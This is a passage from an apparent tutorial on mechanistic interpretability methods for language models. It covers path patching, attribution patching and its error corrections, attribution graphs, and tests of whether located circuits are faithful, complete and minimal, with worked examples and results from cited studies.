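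3. Run it on $x$ once more, replacing only the receiver's activation with the saved value, and measure the change in logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route that passes through them. The MLP layers can still change in the second step, so a head's "direct" effect here includes routes through MLPs. Studies that also hold the MLPs fixed will get different numbers.

Heimersheim and Nanda give an example of what path patching adds. One part may affect the output only through a second part, or it may affect the output directly while the second part just boosts or dampens the signal. Patching whole parts gives the same result in both cases. Path patching can tell them apart because the first part connects directly to the output only in the latter case.

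A general version comes from Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They copy shared steps of the computation until each route from input to output has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, both of which add to the residual stream, the output becomes

$$f_1\bigl(f_0(x_3) + x_2\bigr) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Ordinarily all four copies equal $x$. To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, the researcher changes only $x_3$ to the contrast input.

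Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to test a well-known account of induction, in which a model that has seen "Nathan" earlier in a text predicts "athan" after a later "N". In this account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and a head in the second layer uses these marks to find what followed "N" last time. They tested it in a two-layer transformer made only of attention heads. A score of 0% means being as inaccurate as assuming that the second-layer heads don't matter, and 100% means matching the model's prediction errors perfectly. The routes in the account scored 28.2%. The account had the right heads but left out much of the information that passes between them, and including routes through first-layer heads that look at the current token raised the score to 48.6%.

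The number of routes is the main obstacle to using path patching as a search method. Information can pass through each layer or skip it, so two layers give four routes. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, which give $2^{24}$ routes, or nearly 17 million, even if we treat each layer as a single part. Researchers therefore use path patching mostly to answer questions about a few parts they have already picked out using other scores.

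### Attribution patching

Exact patching also takes a lot of compute when the parts are small. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so scoring all of them on one contrast pair takes over 36,000 forward passes. Attribution patching estimates all of these scores at once.

Write $\delta = a_c(x') - a_c(x)$ for the change that patching would make to the part's activation, and treat the output measure as a function of that activation. Close to the original value, any smooth function is nearly a straight line, so

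$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla_a M(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M(a)$ gives the rate at which the measure $M$ changes as each entry of the activation $a$ increases. If the activation changes by $(0.5, -1)$ and the gradient is $(2, 0.3)$, the estimated effect on the measure is $0.5 \times 2 - 1 \times 0.3 = 0.7$.

The method is fast because backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients in training, gives the gradient for every activation in the network in one backward pass. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, reports that the whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many parts there are.

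The estimate assumes the output changes linearly all the way from $a$ to $a + \delta$. This assumption can fail. For example, let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a)$, which equals $1-a$ when $a$ is below 1 and zero otherwise. Suppose $a$ is 2 on the main prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt.

- **Exact patching:** the output goes from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1.
- **Attribution patching:** at $a=2$ the function is flat and its gradient is 0, so the estimate is $(0-2) \times 0 = 0$.

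In this example $a$ suppresses the output. Reducing $a$ slightly from 2 makes no difference, but reducing it to 0 does, and the gradient at $a=2$ reflects only the slight reduction. If the researcher starts from $a=0$ instead, the gradient is −1 and the estimate is $(2-0)\times(-1) = -2$, while the true effect is −1. So the method can exaggerate an effect as well as miss it.

Gradients can be nearly as misleading for smooth functions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a function that rises by 0.993 as its input goes from 0 to 1, but has a gradient of only 0.034 at 1 because it has levelled off. The softmax that sets a head's attention weights levels off in a similar way when nearly all the weight is on one token.

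### Integrated gradients

The remedy is to take gradients all along the way from one activation to the other and average them:

$$\delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a M(a + t\delta)\, dt$$

For a single part, this equals the exact effect, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. In the ReLU example, $a$ moves from 2 to 0. The gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and −1 for the second half, so its average is −½ and the result is $-2 \times -\tfrac12 = 1$.

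In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a few points, and the result depends on which points they choose. In this example, five points at the ends of five equal steps give 1.2, because three of the five fall where the slope is −1. Four points in the middle of four equal steps give exactly 1. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) recommends midpoints in general. With $T$ steps, using midpoints makes the error shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$ rather than $1/T$, without extra computation.

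Integrating separately for each part would take more computation than exact patching, because every integration point needs a forward and a backward pass, while exact patching needs only a forward pass. The version in common use therefore moves the whole input from one prompt to the other and takes the gradients for all parts together. This takes about $T$ forward and $T$ backward passes in total and usually fixes the flat-gradient problem. But the result may not equal the patching effect, even with unlimited steps, because all the activations change at once, whereas activation patching changes one and leaves the rest alone.

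### Scoring connections

GPT-2 small has more than 11,000 pairs of an earlier and a later part, and patching each pair separately is slow. Edge attribution patching exploits the fact that a part's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier parts. The score for the connection from part $u$ to part $v$ is

$$\bigl(a_u(x') - a_u(x)\bigr) \cdot \frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}$$

The first factor depends only on the sender, and the second, the gradient, depends only on the receiver. One backward pass gives the gradient for every receiver, so the researcher can then score every pair by multiplying the two factors, without running the model again.

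The flat-gradient problem also arises here. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives it as the reason for preferring the version with integrated gradients, usually called EAP-IG. This version replaces the second factor with its average over $T$ points between the two prompts.

*Beyond Patching* uses gradients without a contrast pair. It collects gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt and looks for directions they share, assuming that these reflect the task and the rest reflects the wording. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, its rankings were about as good as those from edge attribution patching, or better. It uses gradients of the weights rather than the activations, so its scores have a somewhat different meaning.

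### How large the errors are

Two papers from 2026 compared attribution patching with exact patching. The first, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), tested models from five families, ranging from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the average error on the five parts with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the whole range of true effects.

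They then added the next term of the approximation. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes, then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \delta \cdot \nabla_a M(a) + \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

For $M(a) = a^2$, when $a$ goes from 1 to 3, the gradient term and the second-order term are both 4, and their sum is the true change of 8. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split $\delta$ into several steps and applied the correction at each step. The table shows the percentage errors for some of their tests. In the factual tasks, the model completes a statement of fact.

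| Model and task | Attribution patching | Plus second-order term | Second-order term, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
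| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too costly |

The correction works very well on IOI in most models, but a single step made the estimates worse in Pythia-410M, where the activations changed too much for a second-order formula. The correction helped little on factual prompts. Integrated gradients did hardly better there, which is puzzling because the integral for one part is exact with enough steps. Either ten steps were far too few or curvature was not the main source of error. The researchers had replaced one token in these prompts with a random one, so a closely matched contrast pair might give smaller errors.

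An error in estimating a head's effect can leave an important head out of a circuit. Exact patching ranked head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 as the seventh most important for IOI. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, which would leave it out of a 20-head circuit. Adding the second-order term raised it to 12th.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, rather than to the patched part itself. When they corrected neurons' scores using only the curvature of each neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%. Examining a part alone therefore can't show whether its fast score is reliable.

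They propose flagging doubtful scores with the ratio of the second-order term to the first:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\delta \cdot \nabla_a M(a)|}$$

On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the scores that were off by more than half, but 64% of the scores it flagged were false alarms. Using the ratio also may not save computation. It requires the same second-order term as the correction, which takes one forward pass and two backward passes for each part, while patching that part exactly takes one forward pass. The correction also doesn't always improve a flagged score. In the ReLU example, the gradient estimate is zero, and Zhang and Wang treat the ratio as infinite in such cases, so they would flag the part. But the second derivative at $a=2$ is also zero, so the correction leaves the estimate at 0. For a single head with a suspicious score, exact patching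 seems the better choice.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) took this more direct approach in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They noticed that on a given prompt, the errors in attribution patching's estimates have the same sign for many neurons. So they patched a small, varied sample of neurons exactly, took the median error, and added it to the estimates for all the neurons they had not measured. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.9, the estimate for each unmeasured neuron goes up by 0.03, and the outlier of 0.9 doesn't affect the correction. They used their remaining exact measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

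With 256 exact measurements per layer, correcting the estimates using errors from a varied sample of neurons reduced the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. The variety of the sample mattered, because using the errors of the highest-scoring neurons to correct the rest made the result worse in eight of nine settings.

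To estimate each part's average effect on a task, they also tried carrying corrections over from earlier prompts to later ones. This cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% for factual prompts in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Carrying corrections over is worth considering only for analyses of at least several hundred prompts, and only after checking that it helps on the task.

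With or without the correction, exact patching of the neurons with the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma-2-9B. This may be the most relevant result for someone looking for an algorithm. The correction mainly improved the scores of the many lower-ranked neurons.

### Attribution graphs

All the scores so far measure how parts affect the output, or one another, without describing what passes between them. Attribution graphs are meant to show the steps of a computation in terms of features that people can interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed the method and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

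They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features imitate the outputs of the MLP layers. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model, which is only a rough substitute for the original. The best version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in half of the test cases.

A local replacement model is specific to one prompt and differs from the general replacement model in two ways. It corrects the transcoder's reconstruction error by adding a constant at each layer and position. It also fixes the attention weights and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values in the original model. These changes guarantee that the local model's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

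With all this held fixed, features affect one another along straight lines. The edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route between the two through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Routes through other features appear as separate edges. A source with activation 3 and $w = 0.4$ contributes 1.2 to the target's input. If the target's other edges contribute 1.5 and −0.2, its input is 2.5, and it becomes active if its threshold is lower than that. An edge weight is thus a share of the target's input on this one prompt.

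The graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the possible outputs and the reconstruction errors. Error nodes have edges leading out but none leading in, so tracing stops there. When a model refused a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the cause of the refusal.

A full graph may have millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers take the absolute values of each node's incoming weights and scale them to sum to 1. They then multiply these weights along every path from a node to the output and add the products to get the node's influence. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Because the scores use absolute values, a highly ranked node may either promote or suppress the answer.

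In Goodfire's graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", most features start from the token "11" and lead to the final position, and they are densest in the later layers. This agrees with what Hanna and colleagues found by patching.

But the graph cannot show why information moved from the year to the end of the sentence, because it treats the attention weights as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a serious limitation. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the prompt but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although the model may have been able to give an answer only because a feature was inactive.

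Ameisen and colleagues checked the edges by suppressing features in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The effects of a disturbance in the original and local models agreed fairly well one layer later, but the differences grew quickly after that. Long chains of features are therefore less trustworthy than single edges, and researchers should treat them as hypotheses to test by intervention.

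Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and over 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter one. Once the transcoder is trained, each graph takes roughly one backward pass per active feature. Anthropic has released tools for building such graphs on open models.

### When a fast score is enough

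The number of parts usually determines whether to patch each one or estimate its score. Patching all the heads and MLP layers of a small model takes so little compute that estimating the scores saves little. Neurons, dictionary features and connections are often so numerous that a fast estimate is the only practical way to begin.

| Method | Cost for one contrast pair and $N$ parts |
|---|---|
| Ablation or activation patching | About $N$ forward passes |
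| Path patching | Two forward passes, then two more for each route |
| Attribution patching, for parts or connections | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| EAP-IG with $T$ steps | About $T$ forward and $T$ backward passes |

Fast scores are better at ranking parts than at measuring the size of their effects. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the rank correlations between attribution patching and exact patching imply that attribution patching ordered a random pair of heads correctly about 68% to 86% of the time. It ranked heads best in Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, even though its error in the size of the largest effects there was 52%. It is therefore reasonable to use fast scores to choose a shortlist, perhaps several times the size of the expected circuit, and then patch every part on it exactly.

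Exact patching is necessary whenever a conclusion depends on the value of a score, such as when a part is near the cutoff for a circuit or is claimed to matter twice as much as another. It is most important for claims that a part does not matter, because a flat gradient gives even an important part a score of zero. If a candidate algorithm for $a+b+c$ predicts that the position of $b$ holds a partial sum, but the fast score there is low, the researcher should patch that position exactly before rejecting the algorithm, even though the position missed the shortlist.

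Even perfectly accurate noising may give two redundant heads low scores, because each can stand in for the other. Accurate scores for single parts also don't guarantee faithfulness, which requires the parts together to reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the model.

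## Checking that the located parts are sufficient and necessary

A circuit is meant to be sufficient for a behaviour, meaning it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network, and necessary, meaning the network can't produce the behaviour without it. Researchers have to test the two properties separately, because a set of parts can pass either test and fail the other.

### From a ranking to a circuit

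The simplest way to get a circuit is to keep the highest-scoring parts and discard the rest, but this requires deciding how many to keep. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" is more likely to be followed by a thing or an event. They scored connections with EAP-IG, then built larger and larger circuits from the highest-scoring ones until a circuit recovered 85% of the behaviour. This took 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models. These sizes depend on the 85% threshold, and a stricter one would have given larger circuits.

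The researcher also has to decide whether to keep parts that work against the right answer. Ranking by absolute score keeps them, while ranking by signed score leaves them out. Someone who wants to know the model's whole procedure should keep them, even if the circuit performs better without them. Some scores don't have a stable sign. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that recalculated scores on many resamples of the same data and left out connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others.

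A different approach starts from the whole network, removes connections one by one, and keeps each removal if the output barely changes. Each test takes into account the connections already removed, but the approach needs a forward pass for every connection, and the result can depend on the order of removal.

### Faithfulness

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, the researcher runs the model on the main prompt and replaces everything outside the circuit, usually with activations from the contrast prompt. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

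$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the output measure, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the "empty circuit", with every part replaced. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the full model and 2.4 in the circuit. In the empty circuit it is −1, because the model now favours the answer to the contrast prompt. Faithfulness is then $(2.4+1)/(3+1) = 0.85$. Simply dividing 2.4 by 3 would give 0.8, and would give a circuit that did nothing a score of −0.33 instead of 0.

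A value above 1 means that the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, often because it lacks parts that weaken this preference. A good average can also hide poor matches on individual prompts. If faithfulness is 1.4 on half of the prompts and 0.6 on the other half, the average is 1. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness in the IOI circuit varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent.

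A test of sufficiency must disable the rest of the model. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that its own experiments replace selected heads and leave everything else running, so an effect on the answer doesn't prove that those heads are sufficient by themselves. Punzo and colleagues ran the model on the contrast prompt and patched in the circuit's connections from the main prompt. Miller and colleagues point out that with patching in this direction, information from the main prompt can also travel through connections outside the circuit. The 85% is therefore weaker evidence of sufficiency than it would be if everything outside the circuit had been replaced.

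### The choice of ablation changes the result

The study that found the IOI circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit again with other reasonable methods:

- Replacing connections instead of whole heads gave much higher values. With the circuit's token positions respected, the median was well over 100%.
- Taking replacement activations from one random prompt, rather than averaging over many, gave lower values.
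- Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those the circuit specifies, also gave lower values.
- Averaging over more prompts to calculate the replacement activations gave higher values.

Some combinations produced values below 0%. The original researchers might have chosen different parts if they had used one of these methods. Changing the ablation can even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. For this reason, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) offers software with six checks instead of a single score.

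Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the same form as the claim about it. If the claim is about connections at certain token positions, the test should replace connections at those positions. As in scoring, whether to replace them with zeros or with activations from contrast prompts depends on what counts as part of the task.

### Completeness and minimality

A circuit is complete if it contains all the parts that matter. The original IOI study defined this very strictly: removing any subset $K$ of the circuit's parts should have a similar effect on the circuit and on the full model,

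$$m(C \setminus K) \approx m(N \setminus K) \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

A circuit with 20 parts has more than a million subsets, so researchers can only try some of them. Many now use the simpler test of removing the whole circuit from the model and checking that the behaviour disappears, which is also the usual test of whether a circuit is necessary.

A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, turned all three requirements into thresholds for a transformer that writes equations to fit data. With $s$ as the model's accuracy on the symbol under study, their conditions are

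$$|s(N) - s(C)| \le \delta_f \qquad s(N \setminus C) \le \delta_c \qquad |s(N) - s(C \setminus c)| \ge \delta_f \ \text{ for each part } c$$

for faithfulness, completeness and minimality respectively. If the full model's accuracy is 0.9 and $\delta_f$ is 0.1, the circuit must stay at 0.8 or above, and removing any one of its parts must bring it down to 0.8 or below.

It is worth testing the empty circuit, in which every component under study is replaced, before looking for a real one. In one of their experiments, doing this reduced how often the plus sign was the model's first choice from 93% to 16%, but the plus sign was still among the top three choices 99% of the time. No circuit for addition could pass a completeness test based on the top three choices, because replacing every component didn't remove the behaviour.

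### Redundant parts

Suppose a model's output is $\max(a,b)$, where one head supplies $a$ and another supplies $b$. Both values are 1 on the main prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt.

| Replaced | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $\max(1,1) = 1$ |
| $a$ only | $\max(0,1) = 1$ |
| $b$ only | $\max(1,0) = 1$ |
| Both | $\max(0,0) = 0$ |

If either of two heads can keep the output at 1 on its own, removing just one has no effect, so each head scores zero even though the output depends entirely on the pair. A researcher who keeps only high-scoring parts will discard both heads and end up with an unfaithful circuit. Removing connections one by one gives a more misleading result, a circuit that is faithful and minimal but contains only one of the heads. The first head tested can be removed without effect, which makes the second indispensable, so the order of testing determines which head remains.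 Removing the circuit from the full model reveals that a head is missing from it, because that head keeps the output at 1.

The reverse happens if the output is $\min(a,b)$. Removing either head reduces the output to 0, so a circuit containing only $a$ passes the removal test, but it isn't faithful because $a$ can't produce the output alone.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe these cases as OR and AND gates, and add a third type, the ADDER, whose inputs contribute independently. They show that the smallest faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate, while the smallest circuit that passes the removal test needs only one input from each AND gate. Noising can miss part of an OR gate and denoising can miss part of an AND gate, so they search with both. Comparing the results shows which parts matter and how they combine,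 provided the two searches use comparable thresholds. In language models, they found that OR gates usually joined backup routes for the same function and AND gates joined different functions that were both needed.

Redundancy can have a very large effect. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) identified components in transformers that had learned to sort. Removing one of these components reduced accuracy by 3.1% on average, while removing them all together reduced it by 43.8%.

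### Self-repair

In the $\max$ example, the second head does the same thing whether or not the first is working, but backup heads change their output when an earlier head fails. Researchers call this change self-repair, and it can also happen in whole layers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer, another layer's effect on the answer grew to compensate.

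Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right answer's logit after a head is ablated and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

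"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" removed individual heads in several families of models running on ordinary text, and found self-repair in many later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, and varied so much from token to token that the model sometimes did better without the head. One cause was the normalisation before the output. Removing a head tends to shorten the final vector, and normalisation then scales up what is left. The paper attributed perhaps 30% of self-repair to this, and suggested no single mechanism was likely to explain the rest.

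More recent work has found a simpler pattern. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. Rather than just removing the one or two neurons that mattered most, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of those neurons' signal. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons had their normal values, at $\lambda = -1$ they had their values from the contrast prompt, and at $\lambda = 0$ they were halfway between. The contribution of a later unit to the right answer usually followed a straight line:

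$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A unit with own = 1 and $\gamma = -3$ contributes −2 in the normal model, so it works against the right answer. When the earlier signal is removed ($\lambda=0$), it contributes +1. In an ablation experiment, this gain of 3 would look like a repair, even though the unit follows the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call such units counterweights.

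Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 responded reliably in this way, 52 as counterweights and 16 by reinforcing the earlier signal. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, all as counterweights. The 52 to 16 split may not be typical, because they chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two studies covered different tasks and parts.

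This is a good reason to keep parts that oppose the right answer when choosing what to include in a circuit. It also means that a small drop after an ablation may be a large loss partly offset by reduced opposition to the right answer.

### Random circuits, new samples and new prompts

A circuit's faithfulness means little if any set of parts of the same size is equally faithful. Punzo and colleagues therefore compared their circuits with random sets of the same number of connections. The circuits' faithfulness was 86 to 94 percentage points higher, depending on the model, and removing random sets did much less damage than removing the circuits.

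Random controls can also show that a plausible ranking is wrong. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the 324 attention heads of a model of gene activity by how well they recovered known regulatory relations between genes. Disrupting the attention of the top heads had almost no effect on the model's predictions, but removing 20 random heads made them slightly worse, by a statistically significant amount. Without the random control, the model might have seemed too robust for ablation to affect it.

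Heads in the same layer often behave alike, so a stricter control draws the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) used both kinds of control on a copying task and tested the heads on data not used to select them. Five heads had larger effects than the controls, but the evidence that they were specific to copying was not robust. The study also found a programming error that is easy to make. Zeroing a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads doesn't isolate any one head. The resulting scores had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

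To check stability, the researcher repeats the search on different samples of prompts and measures how much the resulting circuits overlap. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections found in both divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 90, the overlap is $90/110$, or 0.82. Punzo and colleagues got overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 from three samples.

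Stability across samples from one template doesn't guarantee that a circuit works on other prompts, as a test of the Greater-Than circuit on a list of years showed. The animacy circuits also transferred unevenly to related tasks, and Punzo and colleagues conclude that the circuits partly reflect the particular data.

### Statistical tests of the circuit hypothesis

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether published circuits have the properties that an ideal circuit would have. They devised three strict tests:

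- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts and lower on the other half. They allowed a margin of 10 percentage points either way.
- **Independence:** once the circuit has been removed, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** each connection should matter more than connections that the researchers add to the circuit at random.

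Two circuits in compiled transformers, where the correct circuit was known, passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small passed none. About 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

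A circuit can fail these very demanding tests and still be informative. Shi and colleagues used a more lenient test that compared the circuits with random ones of various sizes. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. So they clearly locate something relevant to the task, even though they include superfluous parts and don't match the model exactly.

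Passing the equivalence and independence tests means only that no significant discrepancy was found, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests would miss a real one. They also found that replacing only the circuit's activations with those from a contrast prompt hurt performance on IOI and Greater-Than more than replacing the whole model's activations did. This didn't happen when they replaced activations with zeros. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit is therefore not enough to show that the circuit is a good one.

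### Networks with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in most language models, but methods for finding circuits can be tested on a network built with a known one, such as the compiled transformer that reports the share of x's. Miller and colleagues tested three automatic methods on that transformer and another from the same compiler, Tracr: removing connections one by one, learning which connections to keep, and estimating importance from gradients. All three recovered both circuits perfectly. Earlier researchers had reported worse results because they defined the correct circuit by replacing activations with zeros, while the methods replaced them with activations from other prompts.

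Compiled transformers are far tidier than trained ones, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to perform IOI using a circuit they had specified, following the earlier benchmark InterpBench. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a connection inside the circuit gets a higher score than one outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

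For ordinary models, their benchmark, MIB, measures faithfulness $f(C_k)$ for circuits that contain a share $k$ of the connections, and combines the results in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that perform the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is lowest for circuits that match the full model. If faithfulness is 1.5 for half of the circuit sizes and 0.5 for the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5. CMD is therefore the better guide for finding out which algorithm the model uses. The table shows some results for methods that score connections, using replacement activations from contrast prompts. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

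| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
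| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Not run |

The gradient methods recovered much of the known circuit, but none recovered it perfectly. Exact patching did worse than guessing, although it gave the most faithful circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. The methods also rank differently from column to column, so a method that reproduces a model's behaviour does not necessarily find the right connections. One network may contain several circuits with perfect scores.

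### Results since the benchmark

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited researchers to improve on these results, and three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The strongest entry on CPR averaged the scores from four methods. It reached 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. The team that discarded connections with unstable signs did especially well on CMD. IOI in GPT-2 small left little room for improvement, and the team reduced the distance there from 0.03 to 0.02. It did worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

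Arora, Acharya and colleagues (September 2026) reported a much larger gain on CPR in *Matryoshka attribution*. Their method trains the scores. At each step, it picks a random circuit size, partly replaces the activations of parts ranked too low to be included, and adjusts all the scores to preserve the right answer. It led the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Because the method replaces many parts together, its scores should be less likely to miss redundancy than scores from replacing one part at a time.

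But an average of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer several times more strongly than the full models did. Such circuits are useful for finding the parts that promote an answer, but they don't closely match the model's own behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for low values at others. They also point out that large circuits dominate it. Circuits with at most 1% of the connections are the easiest to interpret, but they carry only about 1% of the weight in both CPR and CMD.

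They therefore propose another measure, compactness, which gives small circuits more weight and counts only how often the right answer scores higher than the contrast answer. On this measure their method was better than integrated gradients for some kinds of part and slightly worse for others, so the improvement is smaller than the leaderboard suggests. Most of the benchmark's circuits also consist of whole heads and MLP layers, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that this is a coarser setting than circuits of neurons.

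## Telling where an algorithm is stored from where it is used

A faithful circuit contains parts that a behaviour depends on, but a part that only passes information along can be as indispensable as one that computes something. To say where an algorithm is, a researcher has to separate three claims. Take a model that completes "2+5 is equal to" with 7:

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Certain weights store the procedure | Changing them would change how the model adds | Alter the weights |
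| Certain activations represent the sum | Someone could recover the 7 from them | Train a probe |
| Later parts use the sum | Replacing the 7 there would change the answer | Patch the activations |

Any of these can be true without the others. A model still has its weights for addition when it is writing a poem, but it doesn't use them. In the hand-built network whose output weights were 0, 1 and 0, one unit represented $a+b$ and nothing used it. The last layer of a model may use a sum that a much earlier layer computed.

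### Why importance scores mix up copying and computing

Suppose the model adds $a$ and $b$ in three steps. An early attention head copies $a$ to the position of $b$, an MLP layer at that position does all the arithmetic, and a late attention head copies the sum to the final position, where the model gives its answer.

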